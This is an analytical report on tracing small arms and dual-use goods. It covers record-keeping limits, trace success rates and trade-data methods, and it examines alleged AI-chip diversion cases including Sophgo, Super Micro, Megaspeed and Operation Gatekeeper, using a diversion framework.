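The International Tracing Instrument, which has applied to all UN member states since December 2005, sets common rules for marking small arms and light weapons, keeping records, and cooperating when another state requests a trace. Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* (2006) calls it a modest but significant step forward that involved two compromises, since its commitments are political rather than legal and do not cover ammunition. UNIDIR's *The International Tracing Instrument* lists identification and marking among the persistent problems that have kept the instrument from working fully.

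Under the International Tracing Instrument, states should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all other records for at least 20. The Arms Trade Treaty requires only 10. Weapons often last longer than any of these periods. Conflict Armament Research dated 2,578 recovered weapons and found that 71% were past the 20-year minimum for export records and 64% were past the 30-year minimum for manufacturing records. A government could therefore comply fully with the instrument and still be unable to answer most requests about weapons like these. But neither agreement prevents a state from keeping its records longer or sharing old ones that survive.

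iTrace is the database in which Conflict Armament Research stores its findings. The EU has funded it since 2013, and by March 2026 it held more than 1 million weapons, rounds of ammunition and related items. Its scope is wider than the instrument's, since it includes ammunition, vehicles and commercial goods such as electronic parts. But a private organisation has no power to demand an answer. Governments and companies reply to its requests at their own discretion.

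This gives governments a reason not to reply, because one that answers fully exposes its arms exports to more scrutiny than one that stays silent. The Council of the European Union document tries to offset this by committing Conflict Armament Research to credit states that cooperate and, where a state has not replied, to write that it "cannot pronounce on the legality of the transfer in question". These rules make individual reports fairer, but the collection as a whole is still biased because routes through cooperative exporters are likely to be the best documented.

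### How often traces succeed

From 2015 to 2019, Conflict Armament Research sent 3,087 trace requests and received 1,238 formal replies (40%). About 1,930 of the requests went to governments, whose response rates varied greatly by region. Seven European states answered more than 95% of the requests they received.

A reply does not always complete the trace. The organisation calls a reply "dissuasive" if it contains nothing to build on, "permissive" if it allows further investigation, and "expansive" if it supplies everything requested or more. Most were permissive, and 26% led to a request to somebody further along the supply chain. Even if that share applies to all 1,238 replies, only about one original request in ten led to a further request. The proportion of successful traces may be higher, because a complete reply can make a further request unnecessary.

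Missing records account for much of the shortfall. In 30% of attempted traces, the company or state that held the records had destroyed or discarded them, said they had expired, or no longer existed.

Governments' own results look no better. One indicator for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals is the share of seized, found or surrendered arms whose illicit origin or context the authorities have established. *Small Arms and Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* (Giezendanner, Costa et al., 2026) reports that share as 28%, based on data from 14 states. It is not directly comparable with the 40%, which is the share of letters answered, not of cases solved.

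Success rates also differ widely between countries, which the 28% figure doesn't show. *Measuring the scope and scale of illicit arms trafficking* (2025), from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), found that the countries with high success rates had seized few weapons, while some with many seizures had traced few of them. A police force can investigate each pistol individually far more easily if it seizes 20 a year than if it seizes 20,000. A high success rate may therefore be due more to a light caseload than to a good tracing system.

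### Foreign chips in Russian and Iranian weapons

All these figures cover items made as weapons, or at least include a large share of them. Dual-use goods are harder to trace. In 2017 Conflict Armament Research documented shop-bought drones that Islamic State fighters in Iraq had modified to drop explosives. It traced them to several countries in Europe and the Middle East, but the manufacturer did not share precise sales or export records. The company was willing to act against misuse, though, as it had already blocked its drones electronically from operating in Iraq and Syria.

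Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drew attention to the parts inside weapons. That August the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian military systems, including missiles and drones. Most were from American companies, and at least 80 kinds were subject to US export controls. In November 2022 Conflict Armament Research examined Iranian-made drones that Russia had used in Ukraine and identified more than 500 components. Over 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories had made them, and companies based in the United States accounted for 82%.

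The investigators were good at identifying who made the parts, which is much easier than identifying who bought them. The percentages are also a poor guide to where the parts were shipped from. Many American companies have their chips made and packaged in Asia and sell them from warehouses around the world, so an "American" chip in a drone may never have been in the United States.

The date code printed on many chips shows roughly when the factory made or packaged the part, and so the earliest anybody could have bought it. A chip from 2015 in a Russian missile may have come from a lawfully acquired stockpile. One from late 2022 must have changed hands after the main Western restrictions on Russia began. Even then, the first seller may have done nothing wrong if it sold the chip to an ordinary buyer in a country where the sale needed no licence.

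### Why the trail stops at a distributor

A rifle has its own serial number, but an ordinary microcontroller usually has only a part number and a lot code, which it shares with every other chip from the same production batch. The maker can use the lot code to find which distributors received the batch. The distributors resell their bulk purchases to electronics firms, repair shops and smaller resellers, often without recording which customer received which lot.

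Suppose a manufacturer produces 20,000 chips under one lot code and sells them to four distributors, each of which supplies 50 customers. Any of those 200 customers could have bought a chip found in a downed drone, even if all five companies have kept perfect records. If some of the 200 are brokers, their customers are possible buyers too. The investigator may be able to rule out some of the 200, but cannot tell from the chip which of the rest bought it.

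A licence application names the end user, which would normally fill part of this gap, but Cops noted that many weapon components need no licence. A reseller who ships them to a neighbouring country may have an invoice and a customs form but no statement of what the buyer wanted them for. Even an accurate invoice can be of little use to an investigator, especially if the buyer was a front company that has since closed.

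Distributors also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Their customer lists are valuable, and responding may mean admitting that they sold to a company they barely checked. They have no legal obligation to answer a request from a research organisation.

The Flemish Peace Institute's *Project D-TECT* looked for tracking methods that the arms trade could borrow from chemicals, food and postal services, which track goods better. It called for pilot projects and studies of the most critical components. An individual code on each chip would in principle reduce the 200 possible buyers to one, but only if every reseller scanned and stored the codes. For a part that sells for a dollar or two, the cost of doing this could be a noticeable share of the price. Individual codes make more sense for a small number of components that are expensive or hard to replace.

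### Tracing through trade statistics

When company records are closed, investigators can sometimes use customs data instead. A declared shipment should appear in both countries' statistics, as an export in one and an import in the other. Arms researchers have therefore used importers' records to study governments that don't report their own exports. According to Giezendanner and colleagues, the five least transparent major exporters of small arms between 2006 and 2017 were North Korea, Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. None reported its exports publicly, but reports from importing countries and evidence from embargo investigators showed that they were significant suppliers.

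The same comparison can suggest diversion when both sides report but their figures disagree. Suppose country A records $50 million of chip exports to country B in a year, while B records only $30 million of chip imports from A. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values do not, so B's figure ought to be slightly higher. One explanation for the missing $20 million is that somebody declared B as the destination and sent the cargo elsewhere. An analyst first has to exclude several innocent ones:

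- Goods that left A in December may have reached B in January, and so appear in the next year's figures.
- B may record imports by country of origin. If A's warehouse shipped chips made in Taiwan, B would list them as Taiwanese.
- The chips may have entered a free-trade zone or bonded warehouse that B leaves out of its import statistics.
- The two customs services may have classified the same product under different codes.
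- One country may withhold some figures to protect a company's confidential business.

This kind of comparison became harder to make for Russian trade in 2022, when Russia's government stopped publishing detailed trade statistics. Analysts then relied more on figures from Russia's trading partners and on customs records from commercial data suppliers. They also looked for a second pattern, sudden growth in trade through a third country.

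For example, according to a US government document that *The New York Times* reported on in April 2023, Armenia imported 515% more chips and processors from the United States in 2022 than in 2021, and 212% more from the European Union. Armenia then exported 97% of those products to Russia.

Armenian demand can't explain the increase in Armenia's chip imports from the United States, assuming that the 97% re-export rate applies equally to American chips. For every 100 units Armenia bought from the United States in 2021, it bought 615 in 2022. At that re-export rate, it would have sent about 597 of the 615 to Russia and kept 18.

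A 515% rise can amount to little money if trade was very low to begin with, so an analyst also needs the dollar values. Some of the chips may have been simple ones for household appliances, and some of the shipments may have been returns or repairs. Armenia also belongs to a customs union with Russia, and US objections alone did not make trade between them unlawful under Armenian law. The figures are strong evidence that chips were reaching Russia through Armenia, but they do not show that any particular seller broke the law or that a particular chip found in a missile came by that route.

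Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, applied similar reasoning to company revenue to estimate how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) smugglers had brought into China. HBM is the stacked memory that AI processors need. Two distributors of Samsung memory publish monthly revenue, and analysts had speculated that sharp increases came from restricted sales. Epoch AI treated revenue above the usual level as coming from smuggled memory, assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte, and assigned 80% of the memory to the Chinese company Huawei.

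On these assumptions, every $10 million of extra revenue represents about 667,000 gigabytes, of which Huawei receives 533,000. That is enough for roughly 4,200 of its Ascend 910C processors, at 128 gigabytes each, before manufacturing losses. If the true price was $30 a gigabyte, the number of processors falls by half. If the distributors simply raised their prices or found new lawful customers, it could fall to zero. Epoch AI describes the estimate as "highly speculative" and advises readers to treat it as a scenario. The method can estimate how large a flow might be if the allegation is true, but it provides little support for the allegation itself.

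### TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips

Investigators had more success with the processor inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, because that part was not a standard product. Huawei designs AI chips but depends on other companies to manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, made the original Ascend 910, but US restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

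In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyses semiconductors, took apart a 910B. An AI chip is a package containing several pieces of silicon, called dies. Analysts can open the package, photograph the dies under a microscope and compare their structure with known manufacturing processes. TechInsights found a die that TSMC had made. The Japan Times (2024) reported that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and that TSMC notified the US Commerce Department in early October.

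A teardown normally identifies only the manufacturer, as it did with the parts in Russian missiles. In this case the manufacturer could also use the layout of the die to trace the customer who ordered it, because a contract chipmaker produces each customer's design from a dedicated set of masks, the templates for printing circuits on silicon.

The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* repeated a Reuters report that TSMC had stopped supplying the company, which had ordered a chip closely resembling the Ascend 910. Sophgo denied any links with Huawei. The South China Morning Post later carried a Reuters account in which two unnamed people said that the Sophgo chip matched the one in the 910B. According to TechSpot, the same sources said that Huawei had given its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC as its own order.

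The evidence is stronger for some links than for others. The physical examination supports the finding that TSMC made the die. The match with Sophgo's order comes from anonymous sources, although TSMC's decision to stop supplying Sophgo is consistent with it. The arrangement between Sophgo and Huawei is still only alleged, and Sophgo denies it, though American officials and researchers now commonly describe Sophgo as a front company.

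The quantity is even less certain. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips through front companies. A 2025 letter from the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China gives a figure of nearly 3 million for a single Huawei shell company. Epoch AI values the wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into dies, at roughly $500 million.

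Both counts probably refer to dies, not finished processors. Each 910C contains two main processor dies, so 3 million dies would make at most 1.5 million 910Cs. Epoch AI's separate estimates of Huawei's output allow a rough check. They suggest that in late 2024 and 2025 Huawei produced about 300,000 910Bs, which have one such die each, and 610,000 910Cs. If a fifth of the dies were lost in packaging, that output would have taken about 1.9 million dies. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would bring the total to about 3 million. The published counts are therefore plausible, but the check doesn't show which is more accurate, because Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, may have supplied some of the dies.

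TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first teardown analyses of the 910C. According to the Select Committee's letter, the company found TSMC dies in this model too, along with memory from the South Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK Hynix.

The memory is more ambiguous evidence of diversion than the TSMC processor die, which Huawei had been barred from buying since 2020. US controls on HBM came into force only around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers had stockpiled 13 million stacks by then. HBM is also a standard product that a manufacturer can sell to many customers. A Samsung stack in a 910C could therefore have come from that stockpile or from a smuggler, and the maker's name doesn't show which.

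### From one teardown to a rule for every foundry

US authorities began investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, and Reuters reported that TSMC could be fined $1 billion or more. According to TechSpot, US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, which is consistent with the estimate of $500 million in wafers. TSMC appears to have supplied Huawei inadvertently, but it could arguably have recognised the design before production began because it had made the original Ascend 910.

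In January 2025 the US government introduced the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires contract chipmakers, or foundries, to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI processors unless specified evidence shows otherwise. Previously, a foundry could largely accept a customer's description of its product. The new rule is meant to catch false descriptions before the chips are made, so that they don't have to be traced later.

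Doubts soon arose about whether the rule was in force, because it referred to the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. Alexandra Alper of Reuters reported in August 2026 that John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chair, had warned of "another SophGo-like export control failure" if foundries concluded that the rule did not apply to their chips. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) confirms that he asked BIS to state clearly that the rule remained in effect.

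BIS went further in the rule it published on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule narrows the ways foundries and packaging companies can overcome the presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved or authorised list. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, writes that foundries can no longer rely on performance figures supplied by the customer. The presumption extends to manufacturing processes about a decade old, and the reported pause threatens supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. One disguised order has thus led to checks on many ordinary ones. These checks may be a reasonable way to close the route Sophgo allegedly used, but they fall mainly on companies that have done nothing wrong.

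### Which limits better records would remove

Some obstacles to tracing are practical. Conflict Armament Research recommends that governments keep arms-transfer records indefinitely. Digital storage is cheap enough to allow this, and it would resolve many of the 30% of traces that fail for lack of records. More staff would help the countries that seize thousands of weapons but trace few of them. A legal duty to answer trace requests would probably help most. Conflict Armament Research regards lack of cooperation as the greatest obstacle, and the seven European states that answer nearly every request show that a high response rate is achievable.

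Better record-keeping helps less with interchangeable goods than with rifles, where each improvement brings the investigator closer to one holder. If a chip comes from a batch of 20,000, even complete records can only list everyone who might have diverted it. Marking parts individually would change this for new ones, but a determined buyer could still use the enormous number of unmarked parts already in warehouses and equipment.

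The other inherent difficulty is that most buyers of dual-use goods are honest. Suppose 50 of a distributor's 10,000 customers pass chips to a weapons programme, and a warning sign, such as a sudden large order from a recently founded company, appears in 80% of those cases. If the same sign appears in only 5% of honest customers, it flags 40 diverters and about 500 innocent firms. An investigator who followed up every warning would find an innocent firm more than nine times in ten. Better data can improve these odds, but new companies that place large orders are often simply successful.

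Tracing works best for goods that are distinctive or individually numbered. Nvidia's data-centre processors are mass-produced, so taking one apart would reveal nothing about its buyer. But each has a serial number, so an investigator who recovers one can ask Nvidia where it was first sent, much as they would ask a rifle's manufacturer. Tracing it further depends on the records of the server makers, distributors and data centres that handled it.

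## How have AI chips reached buyers barred from having them?

In most documented cases, AI chips reached China after an ordinary-looking sale to a company that could lawfully buy them. The paperwork named that company or one of its customers as the end user, but the chips then went to somebody else. Much of the evidence has not been tested in court. Some of it consists of prosecutors' allegations, and some of the largest figures come from journalists. The strongest evidence in these cases comes from the guilty pleas of Ting-Wei Sun in the Super Micro case and Alan Hao Hsu in Operation Gatekeeper.

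### From chip designer to data centre

Nvidia designs its processors and TSMC manufactures them. A server maker, such as Dell, Asus or Super Micro Computer of San Jose, builds them into servers, often eight to a machine. It sells the servers to a cloud company, directly or through a distributor, and the cloud company installs them in a data centre. The final customer rents the computing power and may never see the hardware.

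Each company in the supply chain knows its own customer but doesn't automatically learn who gets the chips next. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. That fairly describes a long supply chain but is less convincing for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the hearing, which reportedly bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia.

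Diversion can happen at any stage of the supply chain. Sophgo allegedly placed an order on behalf of Huawei at the foundry stage, before there was a finished processor to smuggle. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the diversion happened just after the server maker delivered to the supposed end user. In Operation Gatekeeper, it happened inside the United States, before export.

Once the chips are in China, resellers can offer them fairly openly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, and collects press reports of companies ordering 200 or 300 at a time. Resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. In one reported case, about 2,000 chips worth some $50 million at the manufacturer's prices sold for $103 million, a margin that can pay for several intermediaries.

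### Super Micro and Company-1

The largest alleged diversion of AI chips involves Super Micro's servers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company;
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office;
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer".

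The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", which Fortune (2026) and other outlets identified as Super Micro.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two men directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repackaged them to hide the contents before they went to China. Super Micro's staff had to approve the sales, so the defendants and Company-1 allegedly gave them false records showing Company-1 as the end user. Nobody involved had a licence to send the servers to China.

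Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million of these went to China, all between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used everything it bought and that most of the servers ended up in China, but they give no figure for diverted servers beyond the $510 million. Epoch AI therefore assumes in its modelling that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted.

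Company-1's purchases averaged about $24 million a week over two years. The alleged diversions in spring 2025 averaged roughly $170 million a week for three weeks. This fits the prosecutors' description of a scheme that became "more brazen over time", although Company-1 may also have let stock build up and then moved it all at once.

The defendants allegedly kept hiding the diversion after the servers were gone. Super Micro's compliance team wanted to check that Company-1 still had the servers it had bought, so the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where the real ones were supposed to be. They allegedly did this for a Super Micro audit in August 2025, then reused some of the replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded two people, whom prosecutors identify as Sun and another broker, preparing replicas and putting serial-number labels on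 them. Digitimes also mentions an allegation that one defendant coordinated with a "friendly" auditor.

Serial numbers are the main reason a data-centre processor is easier to trace than an ordinary microcontroller, but a serial-number label can be attached to a different machine. An inspector who only counts machines and reads labels can therefore find what appears to be the right number of servers at the declared address while the real ones are in another country. Switching on a few of these replicas would have exposed them. The Justice Department does not say whether inspectors were deceived on either visit, and it calls the second deception an "attempt".

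Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The first three match the March charges, and the fourth is new. His sentencing is due in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Sun has admitted conspiring with someone, but his plea does not prove that Liaw took part or that the $2.5 billion and $510 million figures are right.

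Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is awaiting trial. Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, has said that nobody in its current senior leadership knew of the scheme and that it is cooperating with the investigation.

### The orders for Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), it adds a defendant, a Chinese executive called Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that the group diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's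 "most definitive allegation to date" that Megaspeed has facilitated smuggling. Megaspeed is not charged in the case. It has said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry.

Shao allegedly financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who wanted them. According to prosecutors, the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, and one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao is a fugitive, and American officials believe he is in China.

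The new charges describe in detail how an executive might get round his own employer's controls. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Super Micro did not sell to Megaspeed because the firm could not pass its compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In April he thanked Shao for "bringing big business", and in July he asked, "can you quickly order 256 servers?"

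If these messages are authentic and mean what they appear to mean, Super Micro's vetting correctly identified a customer that the company should not supply, and a senior executive then arranged for that customer to buy under another name. More thorough vetting of Megaspeed would not have helped at that point. Somebody would have had to ask why a Japanese company suddenly needed 1,000 AI servers and where it planned to put them.

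Megaspeed is probably not the Company-1 of the March indictment. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that the two appeared to be different firms, since Megaspeed's reported suppliers were Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres. The December charges are consistent with this, because they describe orders placed through a third party when Super Micro would not deal with Megaspeed. Megaspeed's total should therefore not include the $2.5 billion of servers sold to Company-1.

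### The 50,000 chips missing from the count

Megaspeed was under suspicion well before these charges. According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, containing at least 136,000 processors. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, which left about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for. Epoch AI values the missing chips at about $1.7 billion.

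The gap may have an innocent explanation. Some processors may have been in transit or awaiting installation when Nvidia made its count. Megaspeed may have resold some lawfully, or installed some at sites that Nvidia did not visit. The two totals may also cover slightly different periods. None of these is implausible for a young company that was expanding quickly, but together they would have to account for more than a third of everything Megaspeed had imported. Epoch AI treats investigative reporting as weaker evidence than an indictment, so its range for the number of Megaspeed chips actually diverted starts at zero, while its range for Super Micro starts at half the alleged total.

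The December charges would explain little of the gap even if prosecutors proved them in full. At eight processors per server, 1,000 servers hold about 8,000 processors. Those servers may not appear among Megaspeed's imports, because a Japanese company was supposed to place the order.

In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200, had turned up at a data centre in Shanghai. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, notes that the site is linked to Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025. The charges of 8 December do not name her or allege that she did anything wrong. The discovery is evidence that restricted chips reached China, but an investigator would need their serial numbers and Nvidia's sales records to establish whether Megaspeed ever owned them.

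### What Nvidia's chief executive told Congress

Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees in an 11-hour closed session on 1 December 2026. In a prepared statement, he said he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He added that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". These statements describe what Huang and Nvidia believed, so they could all be true even if thousands of Megaspeed's chips were in China.

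Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after the session that Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which Huang had previously denied. The reported concession was about Nvidia's chips in general and did not extend to Megaspeed.

The committee's Republican majority published its own summary, which Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports. According to the summary, Huang did not know or could not recall:

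- how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or how much it had earned from them;
- what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed or Alice Huang;
- why Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

The head of a very large business may reasonably not know one customer's figures, but Megaspeed had reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware in about two years, and Nvidia had blocked further sales to it in June 2025.

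On 3 December Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee, and this time he apparently gave a reason for the block. According to a Fortune headline from that day, which Oreskovic links to, he said Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because the company would not open some boxes. He also told lawmakers that week that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. The refusal was a sensible reason to stop selling, given what prosecutors say was in Company-1's boxes two months later, though it does not prove what was in Megaspeed's.

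Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. This matters for due diligence because employees may be slower to question a customer if their chief executive is close to its management. However, Nvidia's vetting staff may not have known about the relationship, in which case it could hardly have influenced them.

Lawmakers from both parties were unconvinced by Huang's account. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Huang had repeatedly lied to justify his chip sales to China, and Tim Scott, the Republican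 chairman, promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it".

Meeks also asked the administration why it had not told Nvidia about its national security concerns. Scott ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and to list every "is informed" letter that BIS had sent since January 2025. These letters formally tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and imposed the June 2025 block voluntarily. According to a government timeline, Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records a month before the block. The block therefore shows that Nvidia was willing to act without a formal order, but it is not evidence that Nvidia spotted the problem before the government did.

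The lack of a letter helps Nvidia's case, but a seller that ignores obvious warning signs can still be liable. So far, nobody has charged the company or its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, testified that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer. Reuters reported the testimony, which a House committee released on 7 December, in *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). Super Micro, by contrast, allegedly found that Megaspeed could not pass its checks.

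The two companies may have assessed Megaspeed at different times and with different information. New cloud companies often have no revenue, so a lack of revenue alone means little. Unclear ownership is harder to excuse, because a seller can't apply the licence rule for Chinese-owned companies without knowing who owns its customer.

### Operation Gatekeeper and smaller exporters

Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025, concerned a network that bought its chips in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* puts the value of its exports and attempted exports to mainland China and Hong Kong at at least $160 million. From 2023, the network allegedly used straw purchasers, who buy goods for a hidden customer, to pretend that the chips were for users in the United States or places such as Taiwan and Thailand.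 Workers at American warehouses allegedly disguised the goods, and the network allegedly described them falsely in its paperwork.

The defendants included the Canadian head of an IT company in Virginia and the Chinese owner of a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that each conspired independently with employees of a logistics company in Hong Kong and an AI company in mainland China.

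The network benefited from buying inside the United States because a domestic sale does not normally need an export licence, so no licensing officer reviews the buyer. The government's first chance to see the chips is when they leave the country, and it then relies on an export declaration that the smugglers or their agents prepared.

Alan Hao Hsu has pleaded guilty in the case, under an agreement dated October 2025. Hsu received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Epoch AI attributes 1,776 H100 chips to Hsu's company, Hao Global, and, citing the plea deal, believes they reached China. The two figures are consistent, since $50 million divided by 1,776 is about $28,000 a chip, a little above the $25,000 that Epoch AI's figures imply for several other cases.

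The Hsu case is probably the best-established diversion of the group, because there is an admission, a chip count and a record of payments. It is also small. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1's $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, about 45 times as many as in the Hsu case.

Two other American cases involved small companies with no obvious reason to buy AI chips. Prosecutors allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a Florida front company, to buy chips and send them to China from 2023 to 2025. They say the group used fake contracts that named end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Epoch AI counts 400 chips in that case. The alleged conspirators received nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China.

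The other company, ALX Solutions of California, was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips it later exported. Its two operators allegedly sent shipments through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, and took payment from Chinese companies that were not listed as recipients. ALX also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster.

An attentive seller had a reasonable chance of noticing these two routes. An order for data-centre processors from a company called Janford Realtor should raise questions, because the name suggests a property business. The Super Micro route was much better hidden, because employees of the seller allegedly helped to design it and Company-1 could pass for a normal customer. Large cases are still appearing. Constantin reports that in autumn 2026 prosecutors charged another California man with sending $300 million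 of AI servers to China.

### Coding the cases with the Diversion Analysis Framework

Applied to the chip cases, the framework's four elements give the following result.

| Case and evidence | Enabling factors | Point of diversion | Method | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers sold to Company-1 (alleged; Sun has admitted conspiracy) | Deception: false end-user records, pass-through company, brokers, replica servers | Transfer | Rerouting through Southeast Asia | Liaw, Chang, Sun, other brokers, Company-1's executives, a logistics firm |
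| Servers for Megaspeed and other customers (alleged) | Deception: front companies, hidden buyer | Transfer | Orders in another company's name, then shipment to China | Shao, Liaw, Chang, Sun, Megaspeed |
| Gap in Megaspeed's chips (reported) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Operation Gatekeeper (alleged; Hsu has admitted guilt) | Deception: straw purchasers, disguised goods, false papers | Transfer | Export under false descriptions | Hsu, two other businessmen, employees of logistics and AI companies |
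| Janford Realtor and ALX Solutions (alleged) | Deception: front company, false contracts and export papers | Transfer | Rerouting through third countries | Company operators, intermediaries |

The deception category fits very well, because every case with known facts involves misused documents and a company that hid the real buyer, as in the *Otterloo* case. The framework also usefully distinguishes deceived end users from complicit ones. Company-1 resembles a complicit one, Burkina Faso's defence ministry, which issued a genuine certificate for weapons it then passed on to Liberia. If a Super Micro compliance officer had called Company-1 to check an order, its executives would have confirmed it.

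The case also fits diversion during transfer, though imperfectly, since that category covers diversion before the authorised end user receives the goods. Company-1 received its servers, so on paper the transfer was complete and the loss came later, from private storage. If the allegations are true, however, Company-1 was never going to use the servers and was only a stop on the way to China. A coder who accepted the paperwork would classify the case as diversion from stockpiles and might recommend better warehouse security.

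The methods are less informative. For diversion during transfer, the framework distinguishes rerouting by aircraft from rerouting by ship. That tells an inspector where to look for tons of rifles, but it matters less for servers, which can travel either way in ordinary freight. It is more useful to know who placed the order and in whose name, which the framework records under enabling factors.

Several categories of diversion don't appear in these cases. Nobody captured a chip in battle, deserted with one or kept one after a relative's death, and the cases involve no armed groups or collapsed states. AI processors are expensive, recent and dependent on a data centre's power and cooling, so they don't circulate for decades among people with no connection to the original buyer.

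The framework's category of unauthorised cross-border movement covers items that are lawful in the country they leave and unlawful in the one they enter. AI chip smuggling is nearly the reverse. A smuggled B200 is lawful to sell in China, and the offence is against the law of the United States, which the chip may have left months earlier. The authorities where the chips end up therefore have no reason to seize them, so investigators lose an advantage they usually have in arms cases.

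The category of non-regularisation has no cases so far, but may soon have some. After 17 February 2027, BIS will require a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre that keeps doing so without one will resemble a gun owner who doesn't reapply after the law changes.

The Megaspeed gap has no code because the framework lacks an "unclear" category. Coding 50,000 processors as diverted during transfer would be a guess, and it would amount to an accusation of smuggling based on a discrepancy in a count.

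### The seller who does not ask

The framework does not easily account for a seller who takes no part in a diversion but has a financial reason not to discover it. The institutional weaknesses it covers are mostly those of states, such as corruption or poor regulation. The actors it covers are those who help to plan or carry out a diversion. Liaw fits that description if the charges are true, but a sales department that simply accepts a customer's answers does not.

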